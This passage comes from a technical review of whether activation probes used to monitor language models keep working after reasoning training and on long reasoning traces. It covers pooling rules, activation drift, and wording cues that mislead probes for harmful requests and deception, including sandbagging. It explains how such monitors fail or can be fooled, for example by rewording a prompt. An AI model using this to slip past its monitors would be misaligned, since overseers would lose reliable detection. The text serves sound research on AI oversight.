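Part of that ranking comes from measuring the losses in AUROC. The XSTest probes started at a median AUROC of 0.993, where a loss of 0.05 removes about 35% of the separation between classes (d'). The personal-information probes started at 0.848, where the same loss removes about 19%. XSTest still does much better when the median losses are converted into d', losing roughly 8% against 31% for personal information. However, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), XSTest probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B after fine-tuning on refusals.

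When the old probes failed, the activations usually still contained the information. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, and the median refitted probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without refitting them, by running unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a follow-up test, applying this map before the old probe repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Using a random rotation or a map fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made performance much worse. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had moved the concept within the activation space without erasing it. It also means auditors can repair old probes without new labels, provided they can run both versions of the model.

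Surprisingly, a small add-on breaks probes when distillation on 800,000 samples does not. One possible reason is that some of Duan's fine-tuning used text about the probed concept itself, as when a model trained to remove personal information lost its personal-information probe. Distillation on reasoning traces would be less likely to change how a model processes harmful requests. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Duan's safety fine-tuning left the XSTest probes mostly intact. The studies also differ in pooling and input format. Duan read only the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of raw text. Nobody has run both set-ups on the same models, so the cause remains uncertain.

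### Steering can fail where reading works

The evidence against transfer that looks strongest comes from steering, which is adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 questions designed to elicit 11 kinds of cognitive bias, such as ignoring base rates, for their 2026 workshop paper *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. Each question has a lure, the answer a biased reasoner would give.

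Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction from a linear probe for bias changed how often it gave lure answers. On the three kinds of question where the model was most vulnerable, the rate moved steadily with steering strength, from 31% at one end of the range to 69% at the other. The same procedure had almost no effect on the R1-distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. Across four candidate layers, the rate moved by at most 5.0 percentage points, with no consistent trend. A linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in the distilled model.

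*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for one reasoning model. Probes predicted the final answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

These results don't show that an old probe would fail on a distilled model. A probe needs only a direction along which the two classes get different scores. Steering needs the later layers to respond when the activation is pushed along that direction, which is a much stronger requirement. The push may also have been too weak, since Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed scale, and in some follow-up tests it barely changed the distilled model's predictions after the prompt. They say it remains open whether a calibrated push, or one spread over several layers, would work.

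The best direction for reading a concept also tends to differ from the best direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from the covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference of class averages, holding side effects on unrelated text equal. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's answers 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. For sentiment, it did about as well as the plain difference, but a direction between the two usually did better. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing the concept was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for reading it was.

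Their explanation for transfer between models is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose training stretches the first coordinate of every activation by a factor of four and leaves the second unchanged. A push along (1, 1) in the old model then corresponds to a push along (4, 1) in the new one, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must change to (1/4, 1) to give the same output. The push and the probe started in the same direction and are now 62° apart. If training had only rotated the space, they would still point in the same direction.

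Sadeghi and Becker tested how well probes and steering directions transfer between three chat models from different developers, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. AUROC overstates how well the probes transferred because they start near its ceiling. On the d' scale, they kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than steering kept in 9 of 12 cases. Most of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance, and poor maps may account for some of the steering losses. The models also came from separate families, so transfer between them was harder than from a base model to its own successor.

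### Untested models and longer text

The evidence for reusing probes after reasoning training comes mainly from four model families in only two lineages, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The same developer distilled all four reasoning models with the same recipe. No experiment here tests a base-model probe on a model that long reinforcement learning has clearly changed. A model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a fair test.

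The larger gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments applies a base-model probe to a reasoning trace. Duan's work gives a small hint that results on prompts may be too optimistic. In a check of 12 cases, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompts.

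## Does length alone defeat a probe fitted on short text?

Length alone can defeat a probe, and the best evidence, from one experiment, suggests that the pooling rule is mostly responsible. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the harmful requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. A second probe, with weights trained the same way but a different rule for combining token scores, missed under 2% of the requests in the long prompts, so the concept's direction evidently still worked there. It also raised many more false alarms. The long prompts ran to nearly a million tokens, however, while most reasoning traces have a few thousand.

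Length can also change the activations themselves. Each activation depends on the text before it, so the token score w·x may drift as the text goes on. Drift makes the token scores themselves unreliable, while a bad pooling rule only combines them badly. An auditor can replace a pooling rule and keep w, but correcting drift may require new training data from later positions.

### What position does to an activation

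Position matters most at the first token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows that because this token has no earlier tokens to draw on, its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models put the same start token in front of every text, so the first activation is constant. Qwen2.5 has no start token, so its first activation varies with the first word.

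The first activation also has a much larger norm than usual, 11 times larger at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which covers mainly Llama and Qwen models, describes outliers several orders of magnitude above typical values, and only in the intermediate layers, where many probes read.

If the first token has a very large activation, a score averaged over all tokens can depend on the text's length. Suppose the first token always scores +30 and every other token in a harmless text scores −1. The average is +0.55 for a text of 20 tokens and −0.99 for one of 4,000, so the longer text scores about 1.5 lower even though both are equally harmless. Leaving out the first token solves this for some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of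 the variance in activations lies along the single strongest direction. Without the first position, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Tsatsos's probes average the last eight tokens, so they avoid the first token in all but the shortest prompts.

After the first token, the effect of position seems to fade quickly. Modern models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, but Ruscio and colleagues still found an effect of absolute position in the attention scores, which govern how much each token draws from the others. On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, this effect was strongest in the first five positions, about four times weaker in the next seven, and half of that up to position 25. Little remained after that. If activations follow the same pattern, a question of a dozen words falls entirely within the affected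 positions, while almost all of a reasoning trace comes after them. For a probe fitted on short questions, position would then cause one change near the start of a trace, rather than a drift that builds up over thousands of tokens.

The length (norm) of activations is also fairly stable in text that a model writes itself. Stability matters because doubling an activation doubles w·x but leaves b unchanged, which shifts the score relative to the cut-off. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the standard deviation of activation length as a percentage of its average, three quarters of the way through each of seven models. Across all the tokens of a prompt, it was 479% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 140% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, largely because of the first few tokens. Across generated tokens, it was 11% and 12.5% respectively.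 The one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, was an exception at 90%, and none of the seven was a reasoning model.

An activation can keep the same length while its direction moves away from w. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the direction carries the concept. Probes on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes on the raw ones (81.1% against 81.6% accuracy for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and probes that received only the length did little better than guessing. Stable lengths therefore rule out one cause of drift, but not the more important one, a change in direction.

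The evidence about direction is more limited and comes partly from sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features). In 2024, researchers found that dictionaries for GPT-2 small reconstructed later tokens less accurately than earlier ones, and suggested that later activations contain more features. The two most active features in those dictionaries tracked position, one growing stronger through the text and the other weaker. Scores from a probe whose w overlapped with either feature would rise or fall with position. But the researchers used texts of only 64 tokens, and GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, which newer models do not.

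*AdaptiveK* (2025) found no such decline in a dictionary trained on 1,024-token texts. Its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.954 to 0.957 with the real activations at every position tested from 10 to 1,000. Neither result is strong evidence, because the giant activations dominate the usual measures of reconstruction. One of Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the strongest direction.

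*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested for change more directly, by estimating how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in two pretrained models. The number rose steadily through the text but stayed nearly flat in an artificial comparison signal with constant statistics. If some of the extra variation falls along w, the ranking gets worse. The paper did not fit concept probes, so how much falls along w is unknown.

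These measurements cover far fewer tokens than a typical trace has. Ruscio and colleagues' longest texts had 768 tokens and *AdaptiveK* measured only up to position 1,000, while an average QwQ-32B trace has about 5,200 tokens. There seem to be no measurements of drift beyond a few thousand tokens.

Tests of what models can do with longer text give conflicting results. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved a fact from up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler at least 97% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when statements in the same format as the fact replaced the filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that up to 30,000 blank tokens lowered accuracy by as much as 17% for a Mistral model and 20% for a Llama model, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model that retrieves a fact must still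 have it somewhere in its activations, but not necessarily along the direction w that a probe learned from short text.

### How pooling rules handle a long text

Pooling can fail even with no drift at all. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the scores that a probe gives to the n tokens of a text. Mean pooling takes

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose that 40 tokens in a text express the concept and score +5 each, and all the others score −1. The average score is +2 if the text has 80 tokens and −0.94 if it has 4,000. A harmless text in which every token scores −1 averages −1, so dilution shrinks the gap between the two kinds of text from 3 to 0.06. A cut-off chosen on the short texts, say +0.5, misses every 4,000-token text with only 40 such tokens.

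Whether a new cut-off would help depends on how the averages scatter. Assume that token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. The average of n of them then has a standard deviation of 5/√n, so longer texts have steadier averages. The separation is

d' = (40 × 6) / (5√n)

which falls from 5.4 at 80 tokens to 0.76 at 4,000. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, a large loss but not a total one. Real tokens are not independent, however. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. If every token in some texts scores a little higher because of the topic, averaging does not remove the difference. Adding text-level variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 cuts the AUROC at 4,000 tokens to 0.53.

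Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because 40 tokens at +5 produce a maximum of +5 in a text of any length. But each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If every harmless token has a 1-in-10,000 chance of crossing the cut-off, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is 0.8% for a harmless text of 80 tokens and 33% for one of 4,000. A modest increase in the cut-off fixes this. If token scores are normally distributed, moving the cut-off from 3.7 to 4.6 standard deviations above the average lowers the rate at 4,000 tokens to 1%. Correlation between tokens also lowers the rate. If false alarms came in runs of ten, the rate at 4,000 tokens would be about 4% with the old cut-off.

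*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) shows the same kind of problem on real reasoning traces, using a model's confidence in each token instead of a probe score. A common method averages this confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and ranks each trace by its lowest window average. Mallappa sampled 16 traces from a small reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems and found that this score mostly measured trace length. Ranking by length alone did at least as well, and after controlling for length, the score held no information about whether the answer was correct.

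Other rules fall between the mean and the maximum. Kramár and colleagues, whose work on Gemini contains the best test of these rules, compare several. The moving-average rule keeps a running score e that starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new token score:

eⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·eⱼ₋₁

The text's score is the highest value e reaches. If the 40 tokens at +5 are consecutive, e passes 4.8 within five tokens, however long the text is. The weakness is that e depends mostly on the last few tokens, so one stray token at +9 among tokens at −1 raises it to +4, almost as high as a real passage does.

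A rolling window is steadier. It averages the scores in every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The 40-token passage still gets +5, but the stray token and its nine neighbours average 0.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first turns each activation x into a shorter vector y, and the probe then computes

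score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where v scores each token and q sets its weight. The probe repeats this with several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up the results. MultiMax, their own design, drops the weights and takes the highest v·yⱼ for each head before adding. Their rolling-window attention probe uses the attention weights within each ten-token window and then takes the highest window.

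The pooling rule also has to match the method used to find w. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions on the last token of each text, then scored every token of the same texts and kept the maximum. This did worse than reading the last token in all six cases they tested, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Text length was unchanged, but the other tokens differed from those used to fit the direction.

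### The Gemini experiment

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes used activations from one layer, halfway through the model. The training set had 3,175 items: 1,928 short harmful prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 harmful conversations with several turns. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

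They also chose each cut-off on the validation data, which contained only short prompts. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed harmful request, because almost all real traffic is harmless. Long prompts appeared only in the final test, and the researchers made them by combining short requests with large amounts of ordinary code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit.

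| Probe | Harmful missed, short | Harmful missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, but pooled with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
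| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm columns are for ordinary traffic, and the last row shows the results when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts.

The first two rows are the most informative for a fixed linear probe. The moving-average probe is trained as a mean-pooled probe, on the same data and with the same objective. It differs only in how it then combines the token scores, and in its cut-off and choice of random start. It found the harmful passage in 98% of cases. If a million tokens of code had turned the concept's direction away from w, or buried it in noise, the scores w·x would no longer have marked that passage, and no way of combining them could have found it.

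The false alarms don't undo this conclusion. If we assume normally distributed scores, we can roughly estimate d' from the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless ones flagged. The moving-average probe's d' is about 3.5 on short prompts and 3.2 on long ones, so it separated the two classes nearly as well on long prompts, but its cut-off was too low for them. On the same assumption, raising the cut-off until the probe flagged 1% of the long harmless prompts would leave it catching about 81% of the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues also ran the comparison with a stricter penalty on false alarms, which moves the cut-offs. The moving-average probe then missed 4.76% of the long harmful prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 4.19%, and the mean-pooled probe missed all of the long harmful prompts.

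The mean-pooled probe's failure is harder to diagnose because the researchers report error rates at only one cut-off and no AUROC. A probe that flags almost nothing in either class might still rank the two classes correctly, as in the invented example, where averages of −0.94 and −1 both fall below a cut-off set for short texts. The experiment shows that the mean-pooled probe is useless at its old cut-off, but not whether it would work at a much lower one.

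The attention probe behaved similarly. It stopped failing on long prompts when the researchers kept its learned weights and took maxima instead, but it then flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Adding long prompts to its training data fixed both problems. This shows that the activations still contained the information, but it is weaker evidence that the old direction still carried it, since the new training could have found another one. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short data.

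Rules based on maxima had other drawbacks. The moving-average probe raised false alarms on 75% of a set of harmless cybersecurity conversations built to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the mean-pooled probe. A conversation that keeps returning to a sensitive topic contains many sentences that look harmful on their own.

Several weaknesses make the exact rates less reliable. The researchers removed long harmful prompts whose underlying request also appeared in the short training data, leaving 436 of 2,147. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained, because the researchers tuned the training settings for larger probes. In a side test on short texts with Gemma-2-9B, a base model, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. Poor training could have worsened the results in the table's linear rows, but it can't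 explain why performance recovered in one row and not the other.

### From million-token prompts to reasoning traces

Kramár and colleagues count any prompt of up to 10,000 tokens as short, so the average QwQ-32B trace would count as short. They do not divide the short prompts by length, so their results can't show where mean pooling breaks down between a one-line question and 900,000 tokens. Their long texts are also prompts that someone assembled, and they tested no probes on the model's own output.

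An attention probe could work well on every trace and still fail at the extreme length that Kramár and colleagues tested, so results at that length can be misleading. Suppose that 40 tokens express the concept, and each scores +5 and gets an attention weight of e⁸, about 2,981, while every other token scores −1 and gets a weight of 1. In a text of 4,000 tokens, the 40 tokens hold 97% of the total weight and the probe's score is +4.8. In a text of 900,000 tokens, they hold only 12% and the score falls to −0.3.

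Mean pooling over a long trace should dilute any signal that appears in only a small part of it. A single 25-token sentence makes up 0.5% of a 5,000-token trace, so a probe for something that happens once, such as a mistake in one step, would lose nearly all its signal in the average. A property of the whole text, such as its subject, does not get diluted. Reading only the last eight tokens, as Tsatsos did on prompts, avoids dilution but covers only the final 0.15% of an average QwQ-32B trace.

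False alarms should grow more slowly with length than the independent-token calculation suggests. Suppose the short harmless prompts averaged 500 tokens. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then mean about 2 false alarms per 100,000 tokens, or 18 in a 900,000-token prompt. Yet the moving-average probe flagged only 13.55% of the long harmless prompts, probably because long stretches of ordinary code rarely look like a request for help with an attack. A reasoning trace is more likely to set off false alarms, because all of it concerns the same problem, and a harmless trace on a sensitive subject may contain many passages that nearly trigger the probe.

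The closest evidence on model-written text comes from hallucination detection, which aims to spot made-up claims in an answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares detectors on answers from three models. For Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUC when the average answer grew from 237 to 922 tokens. This is consistent with dilution, although longer answers can also differ in content. Max pooling had the highest average in all six conditions. It did badly for Sadeghi and Becker, but they had fitted their directions on the last token alone.

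*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which probes reasoning traces, pools only over the most recent sentences, because pooling over everything written so far would mix early and late steps and make the score depend on position. Some apparent pooling failures have other causes. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), an average-pooling probe first scored near chance because 16-bit arithmetic rounded away the small difference between its two class scores, and its performance recovered at higher precision.

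An auditor can tell drift from bad pooling by looking at the token scores before combining them. This requires some traces with the concept's sentences marked, and some harmless traces of similar length. If the marked sentences still stand out from other sentences at the same depth, the probe direction w works and the problem is the pooling rule. If all the scores rise or fall together with depth, a cut-off that depends on position may be enough. If the marked sentences no longer stand out late in the trace, w has stopped working there, and no pooling rule will recover the signal.

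## Does the wording of a reasoning trace mislead the probe?

Wording can mislead a probe. The clearest evidence comes from short prompts, where researchers changed a few words or the form of the sentence and got very different scores from the same probe on the same model. The evidence is weaker for text that resembles a reasoning trace, because the experiments on longer text change the subject and the length along with the wording.

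### How much the wording changes

Kou and colleagues' counts of the word "wait" show how much the wording of a trace depends on the training route. The table gives the rates for five of their 120 models.

| Model | Training route | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL, base lacks the word | 0 | under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL, base lacks the word | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
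| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL, base uses the word | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL, base uses the word | 5.07 | 12.68 |

The first and third models come from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Zero-RL raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the base model scored low partly because of the prompt format. The zero-RL model wrote "wait" 4 times in almost 2.4 million tokens, and the distilled model wrote it nearly 2,000 times as often. All but one of the 18 zero-RL runs rarely write "wait". The exception, General-Reasoner, still writes it less than a tenth as often as the distilled model.

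OLMo-3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows where the word "wait" can come from. It wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens after ordinary pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then multiplied that rate. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning recipe for 400 steps from the same base, the rate ended slightly lower than it started. The rates also depend heavily on sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes word choices less random, the released OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens, and 29% of its responses hit the length limit.

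Newer base models increasingly write this way before post-training. All four base models in Qwen's 3.5 generation use the word 0.93 to 1.96 times per thousand tokens. So a trace full of second thoughts may be ordinary text for a recent base model but unusual for one from 2024.

Even a trace that resembles the base model's pretraining data will differ from the texts the probe was fitted on. XSTest, for example, contains 450 one-line requests, and none of them resembles a page of self-correction or the plain worked solutions that many zero-RL models write. A trace therefore differs from the probe's fitting texts however the reasoning model was trained, although how much it differs from the pretraining data depends on the training route.

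Counting the word "wait" is a crude measure of style, because a model can recheck its work without using it. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia fine-tuned on reasoning traces, rarely uses the word and starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The counts also cover only mathematics written in English.

### How a probe comes to depend on cues

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for harmful requests on two public collections, one of harmful instructions and one of ordinary questions. The harmful texts contain words such as "bomb" and "steal", and nearly all of them are commands. Because fitting only adjusts w to separate the two groups, the probe will use harmfulness, vocabulary and the command form, each in proportion to how well it separates the groups. Vocabulary and the command form are cues, meaning features that correlate with the label in the fitting texts but are not the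 concept itself.

A small example shows what this costs. Let the activations have two independent coordinates, each with a spread of 1 in both classes. The classes differ by 1.5 along the first coordinate, which carries the concept, and by 2.5 along the second, which carries the cue. The best w is then (1.5, 2.5), and the class separation is

d' = √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 2.92

which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Now apply the same probe to text where the cue is equally common in both classes. The class difference becomes (1.5, 0), so

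d' = (1.5 × 1.5) / 2.92 = 0.77

and AUROC falls to 0.71. A refitted probe would get 0.86, because it would ignore the cue. If the cue instead goes with the opposite label, the class difference is (1.5, −2.5), d' is −1.37 and AUROC is 0.17. The concept is exactly as easy to read in all three cases.

Both failures could easily occur in reasoning traces. A model usually restates the request before working on it, so "bomb" will appear in the trace whether the model helps or refuses, and the word no longer distinguishes the two cases. The cue could also reverse. A trace that ends in refusal might dwell on laws, danger and victims, while one that ends in compliance might consist of quantities and temperatures. A probe that depends on alarming words would then score the refusal as more harmful.

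### Evidence from short prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wording misleads probes for malicious requests. The probes were simple classifiers fitted on the last token of each prompt, using chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, so the probes' high scores don't show that they detected anything beyond wording.

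Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them again, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the form of the sentence, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. The probes were evidently responding to how people phrase malicious requests in these datasets. They were also sensitive to vocabulary, and flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

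When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the chat models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the model's own knowledge was not the obstacle. Probes on base and chat models also performed similarly, so post-training was not the obstacle either. With the same fitting set, a probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B caught 46.7% of the malicious prompts from an unseen dataset, and one on the chat version caught 41.7%. The gap was even smaller for the Gemma and Qwen pairs.

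Some of the collapse on unseen datasets, where the probes caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts, may be a threshold failure. Those test sets contained only malicious prompts, and Wang and colleagues kept the old cut-off, so the figures don't show whether the probes still scored malicious prompts above benign ones. An earlier study by Fomin, cited in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), measured ranking and found a smaller loss, 8 to 16 points of AUC, when classifiers for malicious prompts were tested on datasets left out of the fitting. It also found that dataset-specific shortcuts among the features of sparse autoencoders did not causally account for the gap. This is the best evidence against blaming every cross-dataset failure on cues. Datasets may also differ in what they label "malicious".

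*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result. Deleting highly predictive words took probes for malicious intent from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing. In the two-coordinate example, merely removing a cue can't push AUROC below 0.5, so the deletion must have made the malicious prompts look more innocent to the probes than the benign ones. The result shows that the probes relied on those words, but it probably overstates how badly they would do on natural text that lacks them.

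As a remedy, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, this improved the ranking on unseen datasets by up to about 4 AUC points. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" or "B" with no explanation worked as well as asking about malice, so the content of the question hardly mattered. Adding an off-topic sentence did not help Llama, so ending every text with the same words was not enough by itself. They tested only prompts, but an auditor could add such an instruction after a trace just as easily.

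### Deception probes and longer answers

Probes for deception transfer even less reliably. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and released the model's responses. A later test ran those responses through five smaller chat models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets of role-played characters who lie, a simulated trader hiding insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For each model, probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were fitted on. Over the 30 combinations in which the fitting and test datasets differed, the average was 0.468.

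Probes fitted on role-play and applied to sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, a pattern that average doesn't show. They therefore ranked the deceptive responses below the honest ones quite consistently, and would have scored 0.73 to 0.84 with the sign reversed.

A cue in the text seems the likely explanation, because the role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the model with 1 billion parameters reached at least 0.99, which suggests that something superficial reveals the label. The test can't establish that a cue is responsible, though, because a model may represent lying in character and failing a test on purpose differently. The small models were also reading text written by a much larger model, so they had no deception of their own for a probe to detect.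 The result is therefore weak evidence about probes on the 70B model.

Longer answers bring the evidence closer to traces. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is any good. Their main measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards answers in the order of the probe's doubts, starting with the most doubtful, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve,

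PRR = (A for the probe − A for random order) / (A for perfect order − A for random order)

so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The short answers are replies to factual questions. The long ones are summaries and explained answers to medical questions.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
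|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On long answers, probes lose almost all their predictive power when applied to a different dataset, and results were much the same for Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still performed well. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains in the activations but that its relation to correctness changes from one dataset to the next. In the terms used earlier, the best available separation is still there, but the old w points in the wrong direction.

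The measured size of the collapse depends on how the answers are graded. The figures above use AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference text. On the medical questions, the probe trained on many other datasets scored 0.04 with AlignScore. When a language model graded the answers, the same probe scored 0.32, close to the 0.36 it reached after training on the medical questions. On one of the two news-summary datasets, however, the probe stayed at chance under both grading methods. Even when training and testing both used the medical questions, probes trained on the language model's grades did worse than chance when tested against AlignScore, so the two grading methods measure rather different things.

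Neither grader is very reliable on long text. In a check with 50 pairs of news summaries, agreement with a human reader's preferences was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for the language model, where 1 is complete agreement. On short factual answers, both scored 0.80 or above. Labels for reasoning traces are likely to have the same problem. A probe can appear to fail on traces because the labels there follow a different standard.

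One cue in the medical answers is a missing explanation. A small group of the answers were only "yes" or "no", and these got low AlignScores. A probe can predict part of the label from this cue, but the cue would be useless on summaries. Stacey and colleagues found that separating the two kinds of answer was not enough for good performance, so the probes had also learned something else.

How a linear probe is fitted also affects how well it transfers. In a smaller comparison across both models, a linear probe fitted by an exact formula had a PRR of 0.12 when trained on many other datasets and 0.05 when trained only on different tasks. The same kind of probe fitted by gradient descent reached 0.24 and 0.26, about as good as the neural network. The gap was proportionally smaller on the original dataset, where the exact-formula probe scored 0.39 and the gradient-descent probe 0.52. A poorly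 fitted probe may therefore score acceptably on its original dataset but much worse on new text.

Stacey and colleagues point out that the datasets in this study differ in length, subject and difficulty as well as wording. The collapse on long answers is good evidence that a shift in the text breaks probes even when the model stays the same, but it can't be attributed to wording alone.

### Cues inside reasoning text

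Reasoning traces have characteristic wording, which a probe may pick up if it is fitted by contrasting traces with ordinary writing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 sparse autoencoder features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the web text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features responded. In DeepSeek-AI's distilled Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of the 100 features selected on mathematics traces responded.

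For features that did not respond, a language model wrote counterexamples, and all 248 features it examined failed. Typical triggers were stock openings such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". This second test is very strict, and few features of any kind might pass it, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find ordinary text that activated a feature and rewordings of a trace that silenced it. The first test is lenient because it counts even a small rise in activation as a response. These were also single dictionary features, which the training method pushes towards simple patterns, whereas a linear probe can combine many weak signals. But a concept direction computed as traces minus ordinary text comes from the same contrast, so it would pick up the same stock phrases.

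Most zero-RL models don't write "wait", so a probe that depends on the word would have nothing to detect in their traces. In models that do write it, training changes how strongly the word indicates an error. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The OLMo-3 base model wrote it after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, and the word's d' as an error detector rose from 0.77 to 1.29. A probe for "the model has just made a mistake" with a cut-off fitted on one of these models would be miscalibrated on the other.

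### The text-only baseline

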